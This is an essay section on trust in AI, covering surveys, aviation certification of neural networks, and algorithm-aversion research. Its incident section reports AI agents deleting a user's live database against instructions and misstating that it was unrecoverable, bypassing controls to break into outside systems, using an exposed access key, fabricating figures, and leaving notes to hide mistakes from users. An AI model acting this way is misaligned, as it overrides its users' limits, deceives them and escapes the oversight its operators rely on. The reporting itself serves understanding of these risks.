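For their 2019 study, Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies developing AI. All six worried that their systems might behave unpredictably. The development lead at a healthcare company had removed some functions to make the system more predictable, and said the team could explain every faulty result so far. A designer at a consultancy used the system only in confined spaces, and a vehicle company had backup systems. Other interviewees accepted a small chance of error and planned to react, and apologise if necessary, when something went wrong.

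Six people are too few to show how common these measures are. The interviewers had also chosen predictability as a topic in advance, so the unanimous concern about it may partly reflect their questions. The healthcare company's decision to give up functions for predictability is better evidence than a stated concern.

In larger surveys, many people report using AI that they distrust. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey*, which about 49,000 people answered, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. But 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output, up from 31%, and only 33% trusted it. The most common complaint, from 66%, was about answers that are almost right. A programmer has to read such answers closely to find the fault, whereas the fault is obvious when a program will not run. Developers can use tools they distrust because they can usually test the code and undo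 a change. The survey predates the current models, and the respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for all developers today.

Doctors' use of AI has also grown quickly. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey of 1,183 physicians, 66% said they used some form of AI at work, up from 38% the year before. Common uses included visit notes and discharge instructions, which a doctor can read before signing. In the same survey, 47% chose more oversight as the regulatory step that would most increase their trust.

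In construction, a shortage of skills may limit the use of AI more than distrust does. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors reported in 2025 that about 45% of some 2,200 professionals surveyed worked in organisations that did not use AI. Respondents most often named a lack of skilled staff as the obstacle. The survey covered the construction industry in general, so it is weak evidence about structural engineers.

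### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation regulators have acted on their caution by requiring evidence. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), conventional methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a design. A neural network's designer usually cannot, but the FAA still holds that designer responsible. It also advises against calling AI a copilot, because the term blurs who is responsible and may lead pilots to expect the system to fail as a person would.

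Some standard software tests are of little use for neural networks. Testers of ordinary code measure coverage, the share of the program their tests have run, because a line that has never run may contain a fault. But every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

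EASA instead asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data and the training as well as the finished product. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its main demands. A manufacturer must show that its data suit the intended operating range and have no critical gaps. It must test the network on independent data and quantify how well the results will carry over to new cases. It must also keep records that trace each version back to the raw data, and show that the network behaves the same on the aircraft's computer as on the one used for training. If nobody can fully explain the network, EASA expects extra safety measures.

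Regulators grade aircraft software by the harm a failure could do, from level A, where it could destroy the aircraft, to level D, where the effects would be minor. EASA will not at first accept machine learning in components at levels A or B, and it accepts only networks that learned from labelled examples before entering service. The industry's draft international standard, which it had planned to publish in mid-2026, also covers only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B.

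Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, chose to start with a low-risk case. It built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore the advice, and the FAA treated it as level D. Collins described the network's design and operating range, explained where the training data came from, and supplied test results. It then agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

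The amount of evidence a system needs also depends on how far people rely on it. EASA told Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026 that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently checks everything it produces. If people act on its output unchecked, the manufacturer should have to qualify it to a standard that matches the risk. EASA added that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, since operators may trust a system too much or too little.

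The rules are gradually widening. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Its draft guidance of June 2026, which was open for comment until 12 August, extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present.

Slow approval can also delay safety improvements. The FAA notes that the latest standards for collision-avoidance systems have already replaced hand-designed scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning.

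### When agents did what nobody expected

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's agent, which writes and runs programs. On the ninth day it deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent also wrote that he could not restore the data, but he was able to. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating live databases from development databases, and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

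OpenAI's agents caused more serious trouble a year later. In July 2026 the company disclosed that agents had bypassed its internal controls during training and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so to solve a test question, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face reported it weeks later (Martin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*).

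IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists six more cases, which OpenAI published on 16 September. In one, a user asked for the names of large lakes, with a web page as the source. The agent worked out the correct answer with a program, then uploaded its own file to the internet to cite as the source. Another agent, looking for a Californian county's earnings figures, used an access key that someone had left exposed online. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote summaries so that they could continue long tasks, and these summaries included instructions to hide mistakes from the user.

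OpenAI also introduced a procedure that lets any employee flag such cases, with technical staff deciding which to publish. Global News notes in *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI warned its reports do not show how often misbehaviour occurs. The company had also acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders reported them. A month later, OpenAI disclosed four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

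In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had not quite met the company's standard on either point. It did give up less often on hard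 tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. OpenAI also paused training some capable models while it strengthened its safeguards. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### When distrust is a mistake

People sometimes abandon a system that is better than the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster, often themselves, to predict outcomes such as how well business students would do. They paid participants according to the accuracy of the forecasts. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and had therefore seen its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

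A single error is a poor reason to abandon a model whose record already shows that it makes some errors. Suppose a model gets one forecast in five wrong and a person gets one in three wrong. Someone who switches from the model to the person after seeing one error will go from 20 wrong forecasts in every 100 to about 33. A 2018 study found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

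*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people doing tasks such as guessing a person's weight from a photograph followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This is compatible with the previous result because these participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. But professionals' reluctance is not always a sign of better judgement. In the same study, those who regularly made forecasts at work gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

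In a meta-analysis of 163 studies, Qin and colleagues (2025) concluded that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than a human and see no need for attention to the individual. For example, they would accept it more readily for detecting fraud than for psychotherapy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined performance in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person alone outperformed the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone outperformed the person. People may have overruled good advice or accepted bad advice, and the average does not show which.

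Experts can rely on AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists needed a way to tell which suggestions to doubt, because distrusting all of them would have meant rejecting good ones as well.

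### When holding back is reasonable

Whether reluctance is warranted depends largely on how much the worst failure could cost, how long the system's record is, and how well the alternative performs. Suppose an employee's mistakes cost a firm $50 per case on average, and a network's ordinary mistakes cost $10. The network saves $40 per case unless it also fails in ways that an employee would not. If each such failure costs $1 million, the network is the worse choice when they happen more than once in 25,000 cases. By the rule of three, the firm would need 75,000 cases without such a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below that threshold. If a limit outside the network caps the loss at $10,000 per failure, the firm would need only 750 cases.

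A firm with 2,000 clean cases is therefore right to hold back if there is no limit, but is probably wasting money if there is one. Caution may be justified again if the firm replaces the network or gives it a different job.

Dietvorst's participants risked only a smaller payment and could compare the model's errors with a person's, so their reluctance gained them nothing. The pneumonia researchers, by contrast, could have sent patients home to die because of an error they had no reliable way to find. A familiar kind of error, occurring at about the expected rate, is no reason to stop using a system, but Lemkin had good reason to stop after his database was deleted, because he was relying on his instruction to change nothing as the safeguard.
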